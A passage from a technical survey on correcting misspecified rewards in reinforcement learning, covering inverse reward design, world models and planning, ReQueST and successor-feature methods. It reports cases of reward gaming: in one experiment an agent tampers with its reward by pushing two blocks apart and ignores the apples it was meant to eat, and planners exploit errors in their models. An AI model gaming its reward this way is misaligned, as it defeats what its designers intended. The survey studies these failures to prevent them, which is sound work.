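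People can also check a reward against recorded behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposed a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between examples of behaviour, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see how their weights scored pairs of recorded landings, and six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials when the designer had seen the agreement score and 20% when the designer had not. The groups were very small and their results varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The tuning was also laborious. Practitioners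 made an average of 44 adjustments each with the agreement score and 50 without it.

These checks work only for behaviour that someone has recorded or imagined. A designer would not think to compare good merging with cars that stop on the ramp forever until they had watched an agent do it. Watching an agent can also change what the designer wants, which Knox and colleagues accept as a legitimate reason to revise a reward. A zero-shot agent could show the designer the likely effect of each new reward within moments. But a weak agent might make a dangerous reward look safe, as the smaller networks did in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

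Retraining an agent on a revised reward requires gathering experience and computing a policy from it, and a method may save one of these steps without the other. Jin and colleagues avoid gathering new experience for each reward. Their agent learns policies that reach every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching, uses them to collect data, and estimates the transition probabilities from that data. For each new reward, it then runs a planning algorithm on the estimates. Their guarantee covers any number of rewards, including ones the designer chooses after seeing how earlier ones turned out, so it suits repeated revision. But each reward still needs its own planning, and the initial exploration needs more data than learning a policy for a single known reward would. Zero-shot methods try to reduce the computation for each new reward as well, by doing most of it in pretraining.

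Whether learning the environment first is worthwhile depends on how many rewards the agent will receive. A designer who needs one behaviour and expects to revise its reward twice may do better with ordinary training, especially if each run takes only ten minutes.

**Transitions don't depend on the reward.** This is true by definition when the environment is fixed, and for a fixed policy the value separates neatly into two parts:

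$$V^{\pi}_r(s) = \sum_{s^+} M^{\pi}(s, s^+)\, r(s^+)$$

Here $M^{\pi}(s, s^+)$ is the successor measure for visits to $s^+$ starting from $s$. A new reward changes only $r$, but the successor measure describes a single policy, and the best policy usually changes with the reward. If the cleaning robot has learned only where turning left leads, it can calculate the value of turning left under any reward, but not of turning right. It therefore needs the successor measures of many policies, or a model of single steps from which it can calculate them.

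An agent that learns its environment first and receives rewards later can try everything if the environment is small, but in a large one someone has to decide what data to collect and what to record about each state. Jeen points out that nobody can prepare an agent for every situation it will face. In Di Ventura and colleagues' framework, the designer may aim for all possible rewards or only a subset of interest, and that choice is already a guess about future tasks. Suppose the cleaning robot records how much dust it picks up but not how much it spills. When the designer later discovers the spilling, no reward based on those records can penalise it directly, and the robot has to collect new data. The designer's failure to think of spilling would then cause the same trouble as before, but during data collection instead of reward design.

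Learning the environment first can therefore make a known error quicker to correct, but this argument gives no reason to expect that the designer will notice the error or know what to write instead. In the grid-world study, training took only minutes, yet most participants still submitted a wrong reward. Faster revision might even encourage designers to keep adjusting a reward until it does well on a faulty test.

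### Treating the reward as evidence

Another response to misspecification is to make the agent uncertain about its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the proxy reward as the definition of the goal, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence about the goal. The paper assumes that a designer writes a proxy with certain environments in mind and makes sure it works reasonably well there. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in those environments are then equally plausible, whichever one the designer wrote.

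The method describes a reward by a list of weights, one for each feature of the environment, such as a type of ground. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights of the proxy and $w$ a candidate for the true weights. The agent works out how it would behave in the training environment $\tilde{M}$ if it followed the proxy, and counts how much of each feature it would meet on average. These counts form the list $\tilde{\phi}$, so $w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}$ is the value of that behaviour if $w$ is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $w$ is

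$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the agent sees the proxy, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. It prevents the agent from favouring a candidate merely because that candidate gives high values to everything.

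Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot tested it in a house where the door to room R was locked. The two candidates for the true reward both give 0.8 per step in room L, but one gives +1 in room R and the other gives −1. The robot initially considers them equally likely. With the door locked, the robot goes to room L under every proxy, so the designer's choice of proxy gives it no information about room R, and it still considers the candidates equally likely. The robot then moves to a house where the door is open. If it plans for the worse candidate, turning right is worth −10 and turning left is worth 8, so it turns left even though the proxy gives +1 for room R.

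If the door was open during testing, however, the proxy would have sent the robot into room R, and the robot would infer that the designer had considered this and wanted it. With $\beta = 1$ and two possible proxies, one leading left and one right, the odds in favour of room R become more than 50 million to one. Inverse reward design can therefore make the agent more confident of a mistake in situations the designer considered, although it helps with those the designer never considered.

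Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts but failed in harder ones. But 17% of participants wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, and an agent using inverse reward design could treat those errors as what the designer wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. In the harder version, the robot had no sensor for lava and received only a list of 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The researchers made the proxy reward by fitting a formula to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. None of the examples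 were lava, so the formula's value on lava was arbitrary.

A robot that took the proxy literally often drove through the lava. The other, more cautious robot sampled plausible rewards from the probabilities above and planned a route that scored well even if, at each step, the worst of those rewards was the true one. It mostly avoided the lava because some of the plausible rewards penalised lava. Both robots did worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the behaviour it reasoned from was planned using the labels, which a weighted sum of the 50 numbers can't reproduce exactly. In all these experiments the designer was simulated, and the mistake fit the method's assumptions well.

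The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. The researchers suggest that the robot could ask the designer about such cases. The method also assumes that a weighted sum of the available features can express the true reward reasonably well. Like reward-free learning, it can't penalise something that the features don't capture.

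Inverse reward design and zero-shot learning address different parts of the problem, and a designer could in principle use both. To estimate how likely each candidate reward is to be the intended one, an agent using inverse reward design has to work out the best behaviour for many candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this planning as the main obstacle to using their method in complex environments. A zero-shot agent could quickly approximate those behaviours, but it would still need to know which environments the designer had in mind when writing the proxy reward, and reward-free data doesn't contain that information.

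## One-step models that plan once a reward is given

The most direct way to learn the environment first is to train a one-step model, or world model, to predict the next state. When a person supplies a reward, the agent uses the model to simulate different courses of action, adds up the reward along each, and picks the one with the highest total.

In the cleaning robot's model, "left" leads to room L, "right" leads to room R, and "stay" changes nothing. To value turning left over five steps under the true reward, the robot predicts room L five times and adds the discounted rewards, 0.8 + 0.72 + 0.65 + ... ≈ 3.3. The same sum for turning right is about −4.1, so the robot turns left. Longer simulations bring the two sums closer to the 8 and −10 calculated earlier. In a bigger house, the number of sums soon becomes unmanageable, because a robot with three actions at every step has 59,049 possible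 ten-step sequences.

### Collecting data without a reward

An agent with no task still has to decide where to go. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, sent their agent, Plan2Explore, wherever its predictions were least certain. Alongside its main model, the agent trains five small neural networks to predict the next observation in compressed form. The networks start from different random settings, so they disagree about situations that the data doesn't cover. The agent's temporary reward is the variance of their predictions:

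$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar{\mu}(s,a)\right)^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average prediction, and $K$ is 5.

A simpler form of curiosity rewards the agent for whatever it has just failed to predict. Such an agent could watch dice forever, because it would never learn to predict the next roll. Disagreement among the five networks fades even for dice, because with enough data they all predict the average roll.

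Plan2Explore first trains the model and the five networks on the data collected so far. It then trains an exploration policy inside the model to reach states where the networks disagree. Finally, it runs that policy in the real environment, adds the new records to the data, and repeats the cycle. Training inside the model lets the policy seek out states it has never visited, whereas most earlier curiosity-driven agents measured a state's novelty only after reaching it.

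When exploration ends, a person supplies a reward function. The system uses it to label the stored records with rewards, then trains a network to predict the reward from the model's compressed states. It trains a policy for that reward using only experience simulated by the model.

Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated control tasks in which the agent saw only images. Plan2Explore performed nearly as well as Dreamer, an agent of similar design that received the task's reward throughout, and beat it at making a one-legged robot hop. In another test, Dreamer collected data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. The model built from that data was about as useful for running backward or flipping as one built from random movement, while Plan2Explore did well at all four running and flipping tasks. Data collected by an agent trained on a faulty reward may therefore be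 poorly suited to training on a corrected one.

A model also has to work when the environment varies, for instance when a robot moves between different floors or rooms. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduces WAKER, an algorithm that estimates the model's error in each version of the environment and collects more data where the error is larger. Policies trained in the resulting models were more robust than those trained using several other ways of choosing which version to explore, including when tested in versions unlike those in training.

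### From a reward to an action

Plan2Explore still has to train a policy for each reward. The alternative is *model-predictive control*, which searches for actions as the agent goes along. The agent proposes many action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and scores the predictions. It carries out the first action or first few actions of the best sequence, observes where it ends up, and searches again.

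The planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which describes a robot system from Meta, proposes sequences by the *cross-entropy method*. It draws random sequences from a normal distribution, keeps the ones with the best scores, and fits a new distribution to those. After several rounds, the average of the last distribution becomes the plan. The user specifies the task with a photograph of the desired result, and the planner minimises

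$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \left\lVert \hat{z}(a_{1:T}) - z_g \right\rVert_1$$

where $z_g$ is a list of numerical features computed from the photograph and $\hat{z}(a_{1:T})$ is the model's prediction of the same features after actions $a_1$ to $a_T$. Predicting features is much cheaper than predicting every pixel. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports about 16 seconds of planning per action for this system and about four minutes for a comparable planner that generates images.

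Neither approach is zero-shot in Touati and colleagues' sense, because once the reward is known, the first still has to learn a policy and the second has to plan. Papers on one-step models often call these approaches zero-shot anyway, usually meaning that the agent needs no further data or no training on the specific task.

Planning takes longer than using a ready-made policy. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed agents moving a dot between two rooms for 200 steps. Their planner took 13.4 seconds per episode, while an agent with a ready-made policy took 0.12 seconds. The planner's time works out to about a fifteenth of a second per step, which would suit many slow tasks. A planner that took 16 seconds per action would be too slow for a robot that has to catch its balance.

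With a one-step model, a planner can apply a reward function directly to predicted states, without encoding the reward as a task vector. The designer can also change the reward between steps.

### Planning compared with learned policies

Sobal and colleagues compared six methods on 23 reward-free datasets. Their own method plans with a one-step model of compressed states. Four others train goal-conditioned policies, and the last, HILP, is a zero-shot method. HILP learns a representation in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy that can move in any direction through that representation.

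The table gives success rates for reaching a goal in the other room, averaged over three training runs. The first dataset contains many long, varied trajectories, and the second contains none that go through the door.

| Method | Type | Good data | No journeys through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobal and colleagues' planner | Planning | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | Zero-shot | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | Goal-conditioned | 96.4% | 26.3% |
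| GCIQL | Goal-conditioned | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | Goal-conditioned | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | Goal-conditioned | 86.0% | 8.4% |

The planner came last when the data was good, but it outperformed the other methods when trained on only a few thousand transitions, reaching its goal almost half the time.

The planner's clearest advantage was in mazes it had never seen. Sobal and colleagues trained each method on random movement in as few as five maze layouts, then tested it on new ones. Only the planner succeeded reliably, and the others got worse as the new mazes became less like the training mazes. All six methods had succeeded at least 97% of the time when trained and tested on a single maze, so the unfamiliar layouts caused the failures. Presumably a model that has learned how walls block movement can apply this to walls in new places, unlike a policy that has learned whole routes.

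Another experiment comes closer to revising a reward. The researchers gave the agents trained on good data a new task, keeping away from a pursuer. They changed one sign in the planner's scoring formula so that the planner maximised the distance it had previously minimised, and they reversed HILP's direction of movement. The planner escaped more often and kept further away than HILP. The goal-conditioned agents couldn't take part because they can't be instructed to avoid something.

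These tests use a dot in simple mazes, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results apply to physical robots.

### Robot arms

The robot version of V-JEPA 2 learned from under 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The recordings were not labelled with rewards, task names or whether the person had succeeded. The researchers ran the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the data. Given a photograph of the goal, it moved the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the right place. To pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, it needed people to do part of the planning by supplying two more photographs of intermediate stages and a fixed schedule for switching between them.

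Its successor needs only one photograph. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. They tested the largest on a real robot arm alongside π0-FAST and π0.5, two models that follow written instructions.

| Model | Task given as | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
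|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison is loose, because the instruction-following models were trained differently and given a different kind of goal. Zholus and colleagues suspect that these models failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data, a problem avoided by giving the goal as a photograph. Success mostly rose with model size, but the best planner still failed nearly three-quarters of its pick-and-place attempts. Planning takes several seconds even when spread over multiple processors.

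Changing the model's structure may help as much as making it larger. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around separate objects, reports 86.1% success across four kinds of robot-arm task, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. It scored 83.3% against V-JEPA 2.1's 20% on rotating an object, and 76.7% against 0% on placing one. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its overall score to 58.3%. All the systems had a picture of the goal, so much of the failure must have come from prediction or planning.

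Similarity to a photograph is only a proxy for a finished job, and a photograph can't show what the robot should avoid on the way. But a planner, unlike a goal-conditioned agent, could also penalize spills when it scores plans.

### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A correct reward can produce bad behaviour if the model is wrong. If the cleaning robot's model swaps the two doors, the predicted value under the true reward is 8 for turning right and −10 for turning left, so the robot turns right and earns −10.

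Even small random errors can mislead a planner, because it picks the plan with the highest predicted return. Suppose 100 plans all have a true value of 0, and the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have a predicted value of about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 plans this rises to about 3.2, but the true value is still 0. A longer search can therefore raise the chosen plan's predicted return without making the plan any better.

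Errors also build up, because the model's prediction for one step is its input for the next. A model with a 99% chance of being right at each step has only a 37% chance of being right for 100 steps in a row.

Rigter and colleagues limit the damage with a theorem. Let *regret* be the true return lost by following the policy that is best in the model instead of the one that is best in reality. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

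$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{real}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is the model's average one-step prediction error, measured as the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. The average for $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ is over the states that the policy that is best in the real environment would visit according to the model, and the average for $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is over the states that the policy that is best in the model would visit. The result assumes that the model's compressed states keep all the relevant information and that the agent finds exactly the best policy in the model.

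With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both errors at 0.01, the regret is at most 3.6, when the highest possible return is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same errors, the bound is 396, which exceeds the highest possible return of 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Small errors may do much less harm than this in practice, but long tasks need far more accurate models.

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ explains why a model can score well on recorded data and still fail. It measures the model's error in the states the plan visits, and the planner may choose states with little data because the model's predictions there are too optimistic. The reward is unknown during exploration, so these states can't be identified in advance. Rigter and colleagues therefore replace both terms with the error found by an exploration policy that looks for the worst predictions. The resulting bound holds for every reward,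 and it is why WAKER collects data where the estimated error is largest.

Other remedies apply during planning. V-JEPA 2's planner considers only movements of up to about 13 centimetres per action, because larger ones are rare in its training data. Observing the real scene after each action also stops errors from building up across the task, although it can't undo damage an action has already done. Plan2Explore explores where its models' predictions disagree, but a planner with a task to do could instead penalize plans for that disagreement.

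Training the model on its own predictions also helps. Zholus and colleagues first trained their models to predict two steps in a row without correction, then tested them on a simulated arm that had to reach around a kitchen appliance. Larger models were often no better than smaller ones, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. When they extended the final stage of training to ten uncorrected steps and used sharper images, performance rose steadily with training computation, though the smallest models still got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. In a harder test, the arm had to push an object and return to its starting position. Moving the object towards its target at all counted as success, but no model succeeded until training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations.

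These models predict a single future and don't estimate how uncertain that prediction is. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes predicting a probability distribution over compressed states, which would let a planner take uncertainty into account. The evidence for this so far is theoretical or comes from toy experiments, according to *From Generation to Simulation*.

### Asking people to judge simulated behaviour

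A planner's ability to find loopholes can also be useful before the agent acts. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used a model to generate behaviour for a person to judge, then learned a reward from the judgements. Their method, ReQueST, can be used to look for faults that checks on recorded behaviour would miss.

It starts with a model of the environment trained on earlier data, and several neural networks that each estimate the reward. It then searches for four kinds of behaviour to show the person:

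- behaviour on which the reward networks disagree
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which is where reward hacking should appear
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which should include dangerous states
- behaviour unlike anything the person has judged so far

The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The system repeatedly retrains the reward networks on the labels and generates new examples until the person is satisfied with what the networks have learned. The agent acts in the real environment only after this, using model-predictive control.

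Each search maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$, where $J(\tau)$ measures how useful it would be to label the simulated behaviour $\tau$, and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of that behaviour under the model. Lowering $\lambda$ allows less realistic but possibly more informative examples.

In a simple navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. It started near the goal during training but near the trap in the test. ReQueST's reward networks correctly classified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. When the reward was learned from real trajectories instead, the agent never reached the trap during training, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time.

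The experiment's design favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which let the system request labels for any position, including ones the agent couldn't have reached in training. In a car-racing game, by contrast, the most realistic examples worked best. A program also stood in for the person and labelled every step with the true reward, so the labels had no errors or inconsistencies.

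*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with paid human workers. The agent had to eat three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty workers spent 160 hours exploring the arena as safely as they could, and the resulting data was used to train a model that predicts video frames. One worker then spent 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing curves to show how good each moment was.

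The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the edge at least 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by the human explorers. Leaving those mistakes out of the data did not significantly change the agent's safety.

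A variant of the task tested for reward tampering. The arena contained two blocks, and the distance between them determined an ordinary agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent, which took its reward from the human curves, managed to do the task, though it sometimes touched the blocks when the arena was small.

Even with human feedback, the researchers still needed a hand-written reward. They had asked for reward curves based on the distance to the nearest apple, but the best behaviour under that reward is to stand beside an apple without eating it. So they added a formula that gave a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose high and then quickly dropped, which usually meant that an apple had gone. Simple labels for eating an apple would have matched the task more closely, but an agent trained on them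 ate barely one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the first 500 simulated clips showed an apple being eaten.

ReQueST also depends on the model being able to show the problem and the person being able to recognise it. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where safe and unsafe behaviour barely differ and there are few near misses to learn from. They also think future AI systems might find forms of tampering that people can't recognise.

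### Environment models inside value functions

An agent may learn a usable environment model even when nobody trains it to predict the next state. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, proved that the Q-functions of an agent trained on enough different rewards determine the transition function. The argument uses the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the values of the states it leads to:

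$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\right]$$

Here $g$ labels a reward and $V_g(s')$ is the value of continuing from $s'$ under the agent's policy for that reward. If the Q-functions, policies and rewards are known, the transition probabilities are the only unknowns.

For the cleaning robot under the true reward, the bracket equals 8 for room L and −10 for room R. It equals 7.2 for the junction, if the junction gives no reward and the robot then turns left. Turning left has a Q-value of 8, so it must lead to room L. If both rooms gave the same reward, their brackets would be equal and we could not tell from the Q-value which room the robot had entered.

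Random transitions make it harder to infer an action's outcome from its Q-value. An action could have a Q-value of 7.2 because it keeps the robot at the junction, or because it leads to room L about 96% of the time and to room R otherwise. A second reward gives a second equation, which can help tell these possibilities apart.

Exact Q-values for enough rewards determine the true transition function. With finitely many states, one reward is enough if transitions are deterministic, and as many rewards as states are enough if transitions are random. Both results hold for almost every choice of rewards. Continuous states usually require infinitely many rewards. Training with several discount factors or policies does not generally replace training with several rewards.

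The extraction method, *P-learning*, holds the values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the two sides of the Bellman equation match as closely as possible. This reverses ordinary Q-learning, which adjusts the values until they fit the environment.

Letcher and colleagues tested it on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained agents to move the fingertip to four positions, far fewer than the theorem for continuous states requires. The Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, yet the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. One possible reason is that the method compares the agent's values with one another, so some of their errors cancel out.

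They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. The original rewards had depended only on the fingertip's position, but the new policies did nearly as well as the best possible policy at reaching a point twice as far away as any training goal, putting the joints at chosen angles, and reaching a chosen rotation speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that did better on their training goals also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

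An agent trained on faulty rewards may therefore contain enough knowledge to train a corrected agent without new data. Letcher and colleagues mention this use, noting that misspecified rewards are perhaps inevitable. Correcting the agent would still require training a new policy, which could exploit errors in the extracted model, as any planner could. P-learning also needs direct access to the agent's Q-values and rewards, and Letcher and colleagues have not yet tested it in very large environments.

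## Long-run models that turn a reward into a policy at once

A planner with a one-step model must predict where its plans lead each time it receives a new reward. A long-run model stores this information in advance, as a successor measure for each policy, so the agent can quickly evaluate any stored policy under a new reward. The agent also needs a way to find the right policy for that reward immediately.

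### Visits multiplied by rewards

The Q-function adds up expected rewards step by step, but it is also possible to add them up state by state. The expected reward at any step is the probability of arriving in each state $s^+$, multiplied by the reward $r(s^+)$ and summed over all states. Substituting this into the definition of the Q-function and changing the order of the sums gives

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \sum_{s^+} \Pr(s_{t+1} = s^+ \mid s,a,\pi)\, r(s^+) = \sum_{s^+} M^{\pi}(s,a,s^+)\, r(s^+)$$

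where

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s^+) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s^+ \mid s,a,\pi)$$

is the successor measure. With a continuous range of states, the agent will almost never visit exactly the same state twice, so the successor measure gives the discounted time spent in each region and the sum becomes an integral.

For the cleaning robot, each turn at the junction leads to ten discounted visits to one room and none to the other:

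| Action | Visits to L | Visits to R | Value under the proxy | Value under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × (−1) = −10 |

An agent does not have to follow a policy for hundreds of steps to learn these numbers. The visits to $s^+$ from the present satisfy a version of the Bellman equation:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s^+) = P(s^+ \mid s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[M^{\pi}(s',a',s^+)\right]$$

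Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The first term counts an arrival in $s^+$ at the next step, and the second counts all later arrivals. The agent can therefore improve its estimates using records of single steps, even if a different policy produced those records.

### Successor features

A complete successor measure needs an entry for every combination of state, action and future state, which is far too many for a robot with a camera. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the individual states with a short list of features, $\varphi(s)$. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r(s) = \varphi(s)^{\top} w$. The *successor features* of a policy are the expected discounted sum of the features it will meet:

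$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \varphi(s_{t+1}) \;\Big|\; s,a,\pi\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

The weights $w$ are the task vector. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a factory whose production lines are stable but whose prices vary. The features are the quantities of goods and the weights are their prices, so a change in prices requires only a new $w$.

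Suppose the cleaning robot has one feature for the dust it picks up and another for the dust it spills. In room L it picks up 0.8 units per step and spills none. In room R it picks up 1 unit and spills 2. The successor features are then (8, 0) for turning left and (10, 20) for turning right. The proxy counts only dust picked up, so its weights are (1, 0), which give values of 8 and 10. The true reward subtracts the spilled dust, so its weights are (1, −1), which give 8 and −10.

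Successor features still describe a single policy. To deal with new rewards, Barreto and colleagues keep a library of policies and combine them by *generalised policy improvement*. The agent values each action under every policy in the library and takes the action with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

If the successor features are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as the best single policy in the library from every state. It may still be far from the best possible policy. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a traveller who likes coffee and food. The traveller can go straight to the best coffee house or the best restaurant, or research the town first and then choose any place, including those good for both.

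Suppose the library has one policy for coffee and one for food, neither of which does research. For a traveller who wants both equally, let the coffee house and the restaurant each be worth 0.71, a balanced place 1, and the effort of research −0.07. Research followed by the balanced place is worth 0.93. But generalised policy improvement calculates the value of research by assuming that the traveller will then follow one of the old policies and visit the coffee house or the restaurant. This gives research a value of 0.64, which is less than the 0.71 for going straight to either, so the traveller skips research and never finds the balanced place.

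### One policy for each task vector

Borsa and colleagues trained a single network to cover many policies instead of storing a separate one for each task. Their network identifies a policy by the task for which it is best. If $z$ is a list of weights, $\pi_z$ is the policy that maximises the reward $\varphi(s)^{\top} z$. These *universal successor features* satisfy

$$\psi(s,a,z) = \psi^{\pi_z}(s,a), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a \psi(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

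During training, the agent repeatedly draws a value of $z$ and updates $\psi$ using recorded steps. The features in a recorded step are enough to calculate the reward for any task, so one step can train many policies, including ones the agent has never tried in the environment.

When a new reward arrives, the agent finds the weighted sum of features that fits it most closely. Touati and colleagues do this by linear regression:

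$$z_r = \arg\min_z \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[\left(r(s) - \varphi(s)^{\top} z\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\varphi\varphi^{\top}\right]^{-1}\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\varphi r\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the data. The agent then follows $\pi_{z_r}$, which takes no further training or search.

Borsa and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The four features recorded which type of object the agent had just collected, and each training task rewarded one type. The agents could then carry out new combinations of these tasks, including ones that penalised certain objects, which no training task had done. Using generalised policy improvement to combine the new task's policy with the training tasks' policies worked better than using the new task's policy alone. This advantage nearly disappeared when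 training sampled a wider range of policies.

The features in that test matched the tasks exactly because the researchers had chosen both. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) identifies the source of the features as a basic question for any practical version of the method. A designer who knows the single reward in advance can use it as a feature, but it is harder to choose features for rewards that nobody has thought of yet.

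If the cleaning robot records only the dust it picks up, for example, it has one feature, with a value of 0.8 in L and 1 in R. Regressing the true reward on this feature, with equal numbers of samples from the two rooms, gives a weight of about −0.22. The robot values turning left at −1.8 and turning right at −2.2, so it turns left, but only because the weight penalises picking up dust. If it could also wait at the junction for no reward, it would wait forever. The difference between the true reward and its closest fit is the *reward projection error*.

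### The forward-backward representation

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoided choosing features separately by learning a compressed form of the successor measure itself. Their forward-backward representation (FB) consists of two functions, each of which produces $d$ numbers. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_z$. The backward function $B(s')$ describes how the agent can reach state $s'$. Training looks for functions such that

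$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data that comes from state $s'$. Multiplying both sides by a reward and summing over states gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[r(s)B(s)\right]$$

The task vector is therefore an average of $B$ over the data, weighted by the reward. The policy rule is

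$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

Now let $z = z_r$. If the approximation is exact, $F(s,a,z_r)^{\top} z_r$ is the Q-function of $\pi_{z_r}$ under the reward $r$. By the policy rule, $\pi_{z_r}$ always takes the action that maximizes this Q-function, so no change to its actions can increase its return, and it is optimal for $r$. When states are continuous, a finite $d$ makes the approximation inexact, and the policy may be suboptimal.

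Suppose half of the cleaning robot's data comes from each room, ignoring the junction because the robot never returns to it. Let $B(\text{L}) = (1, 0)$ and $B(\text{R}) = (0, 1)$. Turning left leads to 10 discounted visits to L, and L has a weight of 0.5, so the first entry of $F(\text{left})$ must be 10/0.5 = 20. This gives $F(\text{left}) = (20, 0)$ and, likewise, $F(\text{right}) = (0, 20)$. Neither depends on $z$, because the robot has no further choices after leaving the junction.

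| Reward | Task vector $z$ | Value of left | Value of right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | (0.5 × 0.8, 0.5 × 1) = (0.4, 0.5) | 20 × 0.4 = 8 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | Right |
| True reward | (0.5 × 0.8, 0.5 × (−1)) = (0.4, −0.5) | 20 × 0.4 = 8 | 20 × (−0.5) = −10 | Left |

Because $z$ is a weighted average of $B$, a designer can encode a correction separately and add it to the old task vector. Here the correction lowers the reward in R by 2, which adds (0, −1) to $z$.

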